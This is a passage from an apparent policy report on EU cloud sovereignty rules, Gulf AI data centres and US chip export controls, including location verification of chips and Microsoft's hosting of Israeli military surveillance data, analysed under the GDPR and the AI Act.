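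France already has a stricter test than the proposed level 2. Its cybersecurity agency awards a qualification called SecNumCloud, and since 2022 the criteria have included protection from foreign law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and non-EU shareholders may hold no more than 24% of it individually or 39% together. It must also be able to run the service without giving a foreign supplier access to customers' data.

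These rules allow a European company to use American software. Thales, a French defence company, set up S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology and obtained the qualification in December 2025. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu to run Microsoft's. In Germany, SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud offers Microsoft technology to public bodies. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud opened in Germany in January 2026 with European managers and staff, but Amazon still owns it, so it would fail the French ownership test and the proposed level 3.

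Ventures such as S3NS offer good protection from orders to hand over data, because Google does not operate the machines and should have nothing to hand over. They offer less protection from an interruption in the supply of software. S3NS can inspect Google's updates before installing them and continue for a while without new ones, but a cloud that receives no security fixes becomes dangerous to use within months. Level 3 would require a plan for moving to other software if a foreign government restricted the supply, but carrying out that plan would mean rebuilding the cloud, which is much harder than writing the plan.

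The EU has tried to agree on a common test before. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a first draft certification scheme for cloud services in December 2020. France and some other countries wanted the highest grade to require independence from foreign law. The Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden and others objected that this would shut out good providers and invite retaliation. A 2024 draft dropped the requirement, but the scheme has not been adopted. The new proposal puts the sovereignty criteria in a separate law and limits the certification scheme to technical security, where agreement should be easier. Until the scheme is ready, levels 2 and 3 would rely on national certificates or, where there are none, on the highest standards under EU law.

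The Commission has also used a separate scale for its own purchases. Its *Sovereign cloud framework explained* (2026) describes three thresholds, up to "full sovereignty", and an overall score based on 48 criteria. heise online's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* calls the framework's protection from foreign authorities a direct response to the CLOUD Act. The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system* reports that after the Commission used the scale in a €180 million tender, it received so many questions about the scoring that it published a clarification. An average over many criteria can hide a serious weakness in one of them. The proposed Act avoids this by making every criterion compulsory.

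### Supporters and critics

Euronews' *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (2026) described the response within three weeks of the proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that by November several European organisations supported the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory and worried about market access.

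European providers have a commercial interest in strict levels, but some of their concerns are reasonable. Eurosmart (2026), which represents the European digital security industry, wants officials to review recognised services and approved countries periodically. A provider that meets level 3 today could have an American owner next year. The draft requires providers to report such changes and have their audits reviewed annually, but sets no date for reconsidering approved countries.

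In *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work* (2026), CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, argues for "preserving choice". Choice matters because the large American clouds offer more models and more spare capacity than most European ones, and a public body limited to a few providers may pay more for less. But three companies already have over 70% of the market, and a ministry whose software works only on one company's cloud also has little choice.

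Lawyers at Covington, writing in Inside Global Tech, expect uncertainty to slow public bodies' move to the cloud until governments have finished their risk assessments. They also expect countries to set different levels for similar work. A provider might then need level 2 to serve hospitals in one country and level 3 in another, which would undermine the single market that the Commission gives as a reason for the law.

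The governments that resisted sovereignty rules in the certification scheme may be more open to them since the sanctions on the International Criminal Court. But smaller countries without a large cloud company still have reason to fear paying higher prices to support French and German ones.

### Does a European operator make a model safer?

A model that invents a drug allergy or helps a user plan a cyberattack will do so wherever the data centre is and whoever owns it. None of the four levels requires a test of the model's behaviour. The EU's AI Act covers that separately, and applies to both American and European providers.

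Using a European operator mainly changes who can compel the operator to hand over data. French police can still demand data from a French provider. Under the EU's e-evidence rules, which began to apply in August 2026, investigators in one member state can also order a provider in another to produce data, wherever the provider stores it. This power is quite similar to the one in the CLOUD Act. The difference still has some value for a European patient, because European courts and voters have some control over European police and none over American police.

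Some of the criteria could improve security as a side effect. From level 2, providers must list their software components, get security-relevant foreign code audited and block remote features that could disrupt the service. These measures make it harder for anyone, including criminals, to tamper with a model through an update. The yearly review also gives an outsider a chance to notice problems.

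The same measures could hinder a safety response, because the draft requires protection from unwanted interruptions and makes no separate provision for justified ones. Suppose an American developer discovers that one of its models can help make a biological weapon if a user phrases the request in a certain way. The developer can withdraw the model from its own machines within minutes, but it might have no access to a European operator's machines and would have to ask the operator to act. The operator could do so just as quickly if the two had agreed on a procedure, but the draft does not require one.

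Monitoring for misuse would also become harder, as it does under strict residency rules, because the developer could not see European public bodies' prompts. The risk is small for a ministry's own staff, since their employer knows who they are. The risk would be greater if private companies adopted the same levels for services open to the public, as the Commission hopes some will.

On balance, there is a strong case for European control as protection against foreign orders and sudden disconnection, but a much weaker one for it as a way to make models safe. At any of the four levels, a health ministry would still need to test the model and agree a shutdown procedure with its supplier.

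### Where the proposal stands

Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, have an equal say over the Act, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The Act was still a proposal in mid-November 2026. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of Parliament speaking that month wanted it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry compete.

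Covington's lawyers expect the four levels to be a main point of dispute when the two institutions negotiate the final text. Most of the Act would not apply until a year after it enters into force, so public bodies that sign cloud contracts now must guess which level they will need.

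## AI data centres in the Gulf built with American chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want to host some of the world's largest AI data centres. They have land, money and energy, but the best chips come from American companies, which need export licences to supply them. The US government therefore decides the terms on which the chips are supplied. The Gulf states have accepted more dependence on the US in return for chips, while European governments are trying to escape it.

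### Three projects

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a first phase of 1 gigawatt and a planned total of 5 gigawatts, under an agreement between the two governments. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the work. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase, called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion. The partners said when they announced it that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

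In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, took a seat on its board and agreed to run G42's services on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft itself imports and operates the chips in its UAE data centres.

Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42 is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

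| | Stargate UAE | Microsoft in the UAE | Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the site | G42, through its subsidiary Khazna | Microsoft, with Khazna supplying some new capacity | Saudi sovereign wealth fund |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Microsoft | Humain and its partners |
| Main customers | OpenAI; Emirati public bodies and companies | Microsoft's cloud customers, including G42 | Saudi organisations; SpaceX's AI division |
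| Planned capacity | 1 GW, on a 5 GW campus | 200 MW more, announced in November 2025 | Over 6 GW |
| State of the work | Buildings for 200 MW finished, testing under way | Already serving customers | On schedule, according to Humain |
| Chip licences made public | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, for G42 | Equivalent of 81,900 A100s | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s |

By 8 December 2026, Khazna had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, and they were entering commissioning, the tests done before a data centre opens, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026) reported the same day in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna was also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman, another emirate.

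The Commerce Department announced the licences for G42 and Humain in November 2025. G42's allowance of 35,000 chips would draw 70 megawatts at about 2 kilowatts per chip, a third of what the two finished buildings can supply. The full campus would have room for about 2.5 million chips. OpenAI's and Oracle's chips can be imported under separate licences, so G42's allowance does not limit the whole site.

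Even 35,000 of these chips are a lot. At 40% of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a GB300 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take

**9.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (35,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about five months**

Microsoft's allowance looks larger in the table because it is counted in A100s, a chip from 2020. Measured by total processing performance, one GB300 equals about twelve A100s. If Microsoft uses this conversion, its licences cover the equivalent of about 6,800 GB300s, a fifth of what G42 may buy. The US has therefore allowed an Emirati company considerably more computing power than the public licences allow Microsoft in the same country.

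### The conditions, as far as they are public

American law generally keeps export licence applications confidential, and the full agreement between Microsoft and G42 is not public. Outsiders rely on short official statements, interviews and press reports.

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the chips | The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China; Microsoft's 2024 licence barred people working for Chinese-headquartered organisations | The approved customers, and how much G42 may keep for itself |
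| Screening of customers | US rules require checks on who owns a customer | What G42 and Humain must ask, and who settles doubtful cases |
| Physical security | Commerce set "rigorous" security requirements for G42 and Humain | The standards for buildings, guards and staff |
| Model weights | Microsoft said in 2024 that it would protect any weights it sent | Which models may go there, and who holds the encryption keys |
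| Reporting and audit | G42 and Humain must report to Commerce | What they report, how often, and whether inspectors can arrive unannounced |

The staffing condition, which Axios reported in December 2024, also covered people physically in China and anyone on the US trade blacklist. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres there. At 2 kilowatts per chip, importing the full 500,000 would add 1 gigawatt of demand each year, enough to fill the campus in five years. The licences announced so far are well below that rate.

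In a May 2024 interview, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, an unusual feature of their agreement. Microsoft would therefore not have to sue G42, which is run by the UAE's national security adviser, in the UAE's courts. The penalties would help deter lax security, but they would do much less to deter a government that wanted a copy of a leading model, because arbitration could not recover the copy.

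The closest thing to a published standard is a programme that BIS, the export control agency, created in October 2024 to approve foreign data centres in advance. Applicants had to describe their physical and computer security, list their customers, report regularly and accept on-site reviews by US officials. It is unclear how closely the licences for G42 and Humain follow this programme.

### How to check where a chip is

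The simplest way to check that no chips have been smuggled out of a data centre is to visit and count them. At 72 to a rack, 35,000 GB300s fill about 490 racks, each weighing more than a tonne and connected to liquid cooling. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that this made smuggling from such sites easy to detect. He was right about a finished data centre, which two people could check in a day if they had the serial numbers. Counting is less useful for chips in a warehouse or on a ship, and it only confirms that the chips were there on the day of the visit.

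Recent Nvidia chips can also use a secret key stored inside them to sign a statement of which chip they are and what software they are running, a process called attestation. The signature proves that the statement came from a particular chip, but not where the chip was at the time.

Timing can supply the location. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back at once. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

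**(10 ms ÷ 2) × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km**

from the server. In practice it is usually much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds delay. A signal that went by radio or through newer hollow fibre could travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow 1,500 km.

A server in Abu Dhabi could use this limit to confirm that a chip is not in China, whose western border is about 2,400 km away. The limit is too loose to rule out Iran, which is also under a US arms embargo and begins about 250 km away across the water, because that would require a reply within about 2 milliseconds. A server on the campus could locate the chip more precisely, since a reply within 1 millisecond means the chip is within 100 km by fibre.

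Only a fast reply gives evidence of where a chip is. A slow one may come from a chip in Shanghai or from one in the next building on a congested network, so someone then has to check in person. Smugglers can add delay but cannot remove it, so passing a distant chip's replies through a computer in Abu Dhabi would not make the chip seem near. To do that, they would have to extract the chip's secret key and put a copy of it near the server.

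None of these methods identifies the chip's user. A developer in Beijing could rent a GB300 that has never left Abu Dhabi, and the chip would pass every test. Megaspeed's Chinese customers used chips in Malaysia this way. For the Gulf campuses, remote use seems a more likely problem than missing racks, and only checks on customers and the customers' owners can detect it.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

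The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that exporters need confidence that chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 8 December, Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week on the annual defence bill, which by then included chip tracking (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The defence bill would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports and require the Commerce Department to license remote access.

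*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the defence bill in June, would let Commerce require periodic inspections, timing checks against a trusted server, or periodic "attestations". An attestation here is a company's declaration that all the chips are accounted for, not a signature from the chip. An American company can make this declaration if it continuously controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Microsoft could probably make it for its UAE data centres. OpenAI and Oracle might struggle to meet the condition at Stargate UAE if G42's staff do the repairs, and G42 could make its own declaration only if Commerce decided that it was reliable.

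Commerce would have a year after the bill became law to issue the final rule. It could require operators to report any chip whose location they cannot confirm, and could keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Commerce could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes or a kill switch. The duty would apply when a chip is exported or changes hands, so it would probably not cover chips already installed in the Gulf.

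Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so operators could prepare for them. She says she has no legal training, but the objection is a good one, and Commerce could meet it by requiring surprise visits in the rule. She also notes that the 2025 version of the Act allowed only 180 days for the first requirements.

Cost should not be a serious obstacle for the government. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, costing $12 million through 2031. Ten may be too few if Commerce chooses inspections, since they would have to handle paperwork and licences as well as inspect data centres on several continents.

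Industry has been less consistent about whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account.

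Nvidia has built much of what a timing check needs. Its monitoring software can estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer. The newer Blackwell chips get it first because they have better attestation, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. But Nvidia describes the software as opt-in, and customers install it themselves. Honest operators can use it to show that they still have their chips, but smugglers will leave it out. It would work as a control only if a missing signal had consequences, such as an inspection or a halt to further shipments. Foster wants a law that goes further by requiring an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect.

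### Data embassies

Location checks protect the American interest in the chips, but customers whose data goes to the Gulf worry that the host government might read it. One proposed answer is a data embassy, which is a data centre, or part of one, where foreign data stays under the law of its owner's country. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty. It keeps copies of essential state records there, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission.

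Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar to companies as well as governments. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025, with three kinds of hub:

- **Private hub:** a foreign government uses the data centre exclusively, under its own law and a treaty with Saudi Arabia.
- **Extended hub:** a company runs the data centre under an agreement with the foreign government, whose law applies there.
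- **Virtual hub:** an ordinary provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government has approved. That state's courts can issue orders about the data, and the Saudi authorities help to carry them out.

If Saudi Arabia approved Germany, a German company could use a virtual hub to train a model in Riyadh under German law. That law would protect the company as long as the Saudi government honoured the arrangement. But a private customer in a virtual hub has no diplomats to protest on its behalf, and its data is stored in an ordinary Saudi data centre. If the provider is American, US courts can still order it to produce the data, so the company may have to deal with the United States as well as Germany and Saudi Arabia.

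The draft deals with jurisdiction over data and does little about model safety. If a model in a hub helped someone commit a crime in Saudi Arabia, the police might need a foreign court's help to get the logs.

### Drones and data centres

Estonia put its data embassy in Luxembourg because it feared losing its territory in a war, but data embassies in the Gulf would bring foreign data closer to a war. After the US and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March two AWS data centres in the UAE were "directly struck", and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* reports a second disruption to the Bahrain service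 later that month.

Cloud companies normally protect customers by dividing a region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and networks. This works well against fires and power cuts, which seldom hit two zones at once, but an enemy can choose to hit several. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS gave up on restoring data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to more than one zone. By then, most customers had recovered by restoring backups or copying surviving data to other regions.

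A company that kept all its copies in Bahrain, perhaps because a law required it to, would not have had that option. Strict residency rules can therefore make data less safe in a war. Similarly, a training run can resume elsewhere only if the developer has regularly copied the partly trained model out of the country, but those copies make the weights easier to steal.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supports the American military. In April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Two sources confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. A data centre can evidently become a target because it belongs to an American alliance, whatever it is running.

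The UAE is now revising its plans, according to six people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. They expect the first phase to go ahead with extra protection, but the rest of the 5 gigawatts may be spread across several sites in the country, some underground. Officials are also considering air defences and putting the most sensitive data in mountain sites. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it keeps the project's details under review.

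Spreading out the campus would limit what one missile could destroy. It would also slow conventional training, which needs fast connections between chips, and give inspectors more places to visit. Foreign inspectors might not be welcome at an underground data centre near a military facility.

### Allied capacity and leverage

Developers are short of computing power, and the Gulf can build quickly. Khazna finished its first two buildings about 19 months after the unveiling, with a war for much of the last year. If the full campus held 2.5 million GB300s, it would have the computing power of more than 6 million H100s, close to a third of the world's total at the end of 2025. Supporters would rather have that capacity in a friendly country, under American operators, than in a country with no obligations to the US.

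They also argue that supplying chips gives the US influence. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the US. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of its dealings with Microsoft and the US government. The original version of the US Congress's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) adds that better tracking could let the US approve larger shipments to its partners, so a host that accepts checks could receive more chips.

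This influence should last for as long as American chips are the best. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, the share provided by 35,000 of today's chips will fall to about a tenth of its present level in two years. A host that wants to keep up with the leaders therefore has to keep applying for licences. Chinese developers still go abroad to rent Nvidia chips, which suggests that China has few comparable ones to spare. For now, this weakens the usual warning that the Gulf would otherwise buy from China.

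### Diversion, theft and the host's power

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42 because of its alleged links to Chinese military suppliers. G42 denied the links and said the next month that it had sold its Chinese investments. Selling them would reduce its financial ties to China, but outsiders cannot see who uses its computers. The best public evidence of diversion comes from the Megaspeed case in Southeast Asia.

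Theft of weights is a more serious danger, which a licence cannot remove. To serve a closed model from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to keep a working copy there, in a building owned by a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips help, but the host already has physical access and could spend years looking for a weakness. Since BIS deleted its export classification for weights in November 2026, their protection has depended on the unpublished licence terms and on OpenAI's decisions about which models to send.

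OpenAI also has financial reasons to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes a series of agreements with the emirate's government, its sovereign investors and energy companies. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A developer that needed this money might hesitate to suspend an Emirati agency's access for misusing a model.

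If OpenAI wanted to stop a model on the campus, it could shut down its own software, and G42 could cut the power. The US government could order the American operators to leave and could refuse new chips, spare parts and updates, but it cannot directly switch off the machines. If the UAE took over the campus in a dispute, the chips could keep running for years, along with any model whose weights the new operators had copied.

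## Microsoft, the Israeli military and responsibility for what runs in a cloud

In August 2025, journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's data centres in Europe. Microsoft knew who the customer was and could suspend its services, but said it did not know what the customer was storing. Seven weeks later, it disabled some of the unit's services. A cloud company would face a similar problem if a customer misused an AI model on its machines.

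### The archive of phone calls

A joint investigation by three news organisations used leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. The unit wanted a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, because its own servers could not hold a whole population's calls. The system started in 2022 and usually kept calls for about a month. This let officers listen to the earlier calls of someone who had only just attracted their interest, whereas the unit previously had to choose whose calls to record.

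Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped officers prepare air strikes in Gaza. Several said it had prevented attacks on Israelis. According to the leaked files, Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, but some of it may have belonged to other units.

The Israeli military said it follows international law and that its agreements with companies are "legally supervised". After publication it added that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own statements that it sells Azure cloud services to Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft said that Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes and that the company had not been aware of any surveillance of civilians. But the leaked documents suggest its engineers understood the data would include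 audio files.

### Two reviews

Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military after earlier reports about it. In May 2025, the company announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It also acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers.

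On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for another review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported "elements" of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It has not explained what the unit used its AI services for, though transcription and translation would make an archive of calls much easier to search. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the findings unchanged and gave no figures.

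The May review probably missed this partly because it focused on whether the technology had harmed anyone in Gaza. It also depended on what employees were willing to disclose. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, report that senior people at Microsoft worried that some Israeli staff had not been fully open with headquarters. Several employees who managed the unit's projects had served in it or were still reservists. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), credits outside journalism rather than internal criticism or whistleblowing with prompting Microsoft to act. That is only partly right, because the journalists relied on sources and documents from inside the company.

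Microsoft now plans to vet security contracts more carefully before signing them and to review sensitive projects when circumstances change. It has also opened an anonymous reporting channel and is examining how staff handle security clearances from foreign governments. The clearances may matter most, because an employee who holds one could know what a customer is doing and be legally forbidden to tell headquarters.

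### What business records reveal

According to Smith, Microsoft never opened the ministry's files. The investigators read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Such records can show how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which AI services it buys, but not what is in the files.

If the unit stored a million calls an hour for 30 days, the archive would contain 720 million calls. At an average of three minutes per call, that is 36 million hours of audio, or about 1,000 terabytes at the quality of an ordinary digital phone line. The leaked total for the Netherlands is 11 times that. The alleged archive would have fit easily, but the same space could have held drone video or backups. An email in which an engineer and the customer discuss audio files would be far better evidence, and the investigators could read Microsoft's emails without opening the customer's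 stored data.

A company that runs a model for its customers can examine the requests they send, as AWS does with prompts to some Claude models. A company that rents out only storage or chips would have to break into the customer's part of the machine, and might find the files there encrypted. Misuse of AI is therefore easier to detect in a managed model service than on rented chips. The identity checks that the US once planned for cloud customers would not have helped in the Israeli military's case, because Microsoft knew who its customer was.

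### Suspension and the missing data

Microsoft's terms require customers to put AI under human oversight, and they prohibit uses that harm people or help with mass surveillance of civilians. These terms gave Microsoft a reason to suspend the unit without first proving in court that the surveillance was illegal.

By then the archive had apparently been moved. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the reporters' account that the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes of the unit's data, and that the data was hastily moved after the August story. Sources thought it might be going to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions about this.

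The speed of the connection matters a good deal here. At 100 gigabits a second, copying 8,000 terabytes takes

**(8 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 6.4 × 10⁵ seconds, or about seven days**

At a tenth of that speed, copying would take more than ten weeks, and the unit would not have finished when Microsoft disabled its services.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, alleges that Microsoft helped with the move. According to the ICCL, as reported in The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the transfer began the day after the story appeared, and Microsoft greatly increased the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data can go in and out of an account at one time. If that is true, Microsoft could have slowed the transfer by leaving the quotas alone. Microsoft replies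 that customers own their data, that this customer chose to move it, and that the move "in no way impeded" the investigation. That may well be true if the investigation never used the files, but the move would have impeded a regulator's inquiry that needed to see them.

The unit lost some Azure storage and AI tools in the suspension, and presumably had to spend time and money replacing them. If the reports are right, the suspension did not destroy the archive or end the surveillance. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* suggests that other companies might follow Microsoft's example, or that its rivals might take the business.

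A customer that loses access to a closed AI model is worse off, because it can take its files elsewhere but not the model's weights.

Some customers have negotiated protection from suspension. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a large cloud contract with Israel, Project Nimbus. According to leaked documents described in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*, the contract forbids the companies to withdraw their services even if Israel breaks their usage rules. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* adds that a company that did so would face heavy financial penalties. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations. Google has said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google,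 Amazon cloud services*. The leaked terms and Google's statement could both be accurate, because a customer can agree to rules that the supplier has no right to enforce by suspending service.

Israeli officials had considered the risk with Microsoft too. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* quotes a 2022 opinion from Israel's Justice Ministry warning that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft later acted under its own terms, with no court involved.

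### Complaints in Ireland and the Netherlands

The ICCL complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in December 2025 and submitted screenshots from Microsoft's internal systems. It wants the regulator to consider top-tier fines, which can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, or about $11.3 billion on Microsoft's revenue of $281.7 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the group also wants the regulator to stop any unlawful processing. The regulator said it was assessing the complaint, and Israel's defence ministry declined to comment.

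Another dispute concerns Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch regulator on 7 December 2026 to act against Microsoft for hosting parts of the app. The groups cite leaked logs that Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed. They say that permit holders must confirm their return to the West Bank with a selfie that includes their location, and that the app probably uses facial recognition. They also believe the app could track people around the clock, but do not claim to have proved it.

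The Israeli unit that runs the app says it complies with national privacy rules. Microsoft says that it will answer regulators' questions and that it does not monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons". In early December, Ireland's regulator was still waiting for Microsoft's answers to a similar complaint about the app.

### Controllers and processors

The GDPR divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processors that handle it for the controller. Regulators judge each party's role by what it does, whatever the contract calls it.

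A controller needs a legal basis for using the data. It must also tell people about the use, collect no more than it needs and keep the data secure. A processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, secure the data, keep records of its work and get permission before using subprocessors. If it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law, it must tell the controller immediately. But it has no general duty to find out what its customers are doing. A processor that starts deciding for itself what the data is used for becomes a controller for that use and takes on a controller's duties.

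Cloud companies are usually processors of the data their customers store. The ICCL argues that Microsoft had control over the transfer because it controlled the quotas. This alone seems a weak argument for calling Microsoft a controller, since processors can choose practical details such as hardware, and a quota looks like one of those. The complaint would be stronger if it showed that Microsoft knew what the files contained and neglected one of its own duties as a processor.

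Those duties apply if Microsoft's Irish company does the processing, even though the customer and most of the people recorded are outside the EU. In its guidance on the law's territorial scope, the European Data Protection Board warns that the EU must not become a "data haven" for ethically unacceptable processing. But the transfer to Israel may be easier to defend than TikTok's transfers to China, because the European Commission has recognised Israel's data protection as adequate since 2011. That decision does not settle the status of the occupied territories.

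The GDPR also does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. If a Dutch intelligence agency kept its own archive in the same data centre, Dutch law would govern it rather than the GDPR. A foreign army's commercial supplier probably cannot use this exception, because the EU's highest court reads it narrowly. In Schrems II, the court applied the GDPR to a commercial transfer even though foreign security agencies might later use the data.

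Israel itself probably falls outside the GDPR for most of these recordings, and states generally have immunity from foreign enforcement over military activities. A European regulator could therefore penalise the company that stored the calls but probably not the unit that decided to record them.

### Roles under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses different roles. A "provider" is the company that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The term does not mean a cloud provider. A "deployer" uses an AI system in its work. Most duties fall on providers. For high-risk systems, these include managing risks, keeping technical documents and designing the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer of such a system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs.

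A company that only rents out computing is neither a provider nor a deployer under the EU AI Act. It can become a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system or changes one substantially. Microsoft counts as a provider when it sells Copilot, but not when a customer trains a model on rented Azure machines. When AWS sells access to Claude, Anthropic probably remains the model's provider. A company that supplies services used in a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. This requirement may cover some cloud services.

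Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" from attack. They have this duty even if another company owns the building, so those that rent their machines need a contract that requires the owner to provide good security.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It would therefore probably not have covered the unit's use of Azure's AI services for intelligence work.

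### When patients' data leaks

Suppose a hospital in Ghent pays a developer for a model that drafts discharge letters, and the developer runs it on a rented cloud. Under the GDPR, the hospital is the controller, the developer is its processor and the cloud company is a subprocessor. If patients' records leak onto the internet, responsibility depends on what caused the leak.

| Cause of the leak | Who probably answers for it |
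|---|---|
| The hospital let all its staff open every patient's records, and one copied them | The hospital |
| The developer left a log of prompts open to the internet | The developer; also the hospital, if it chose or supervised the developer carelessly |
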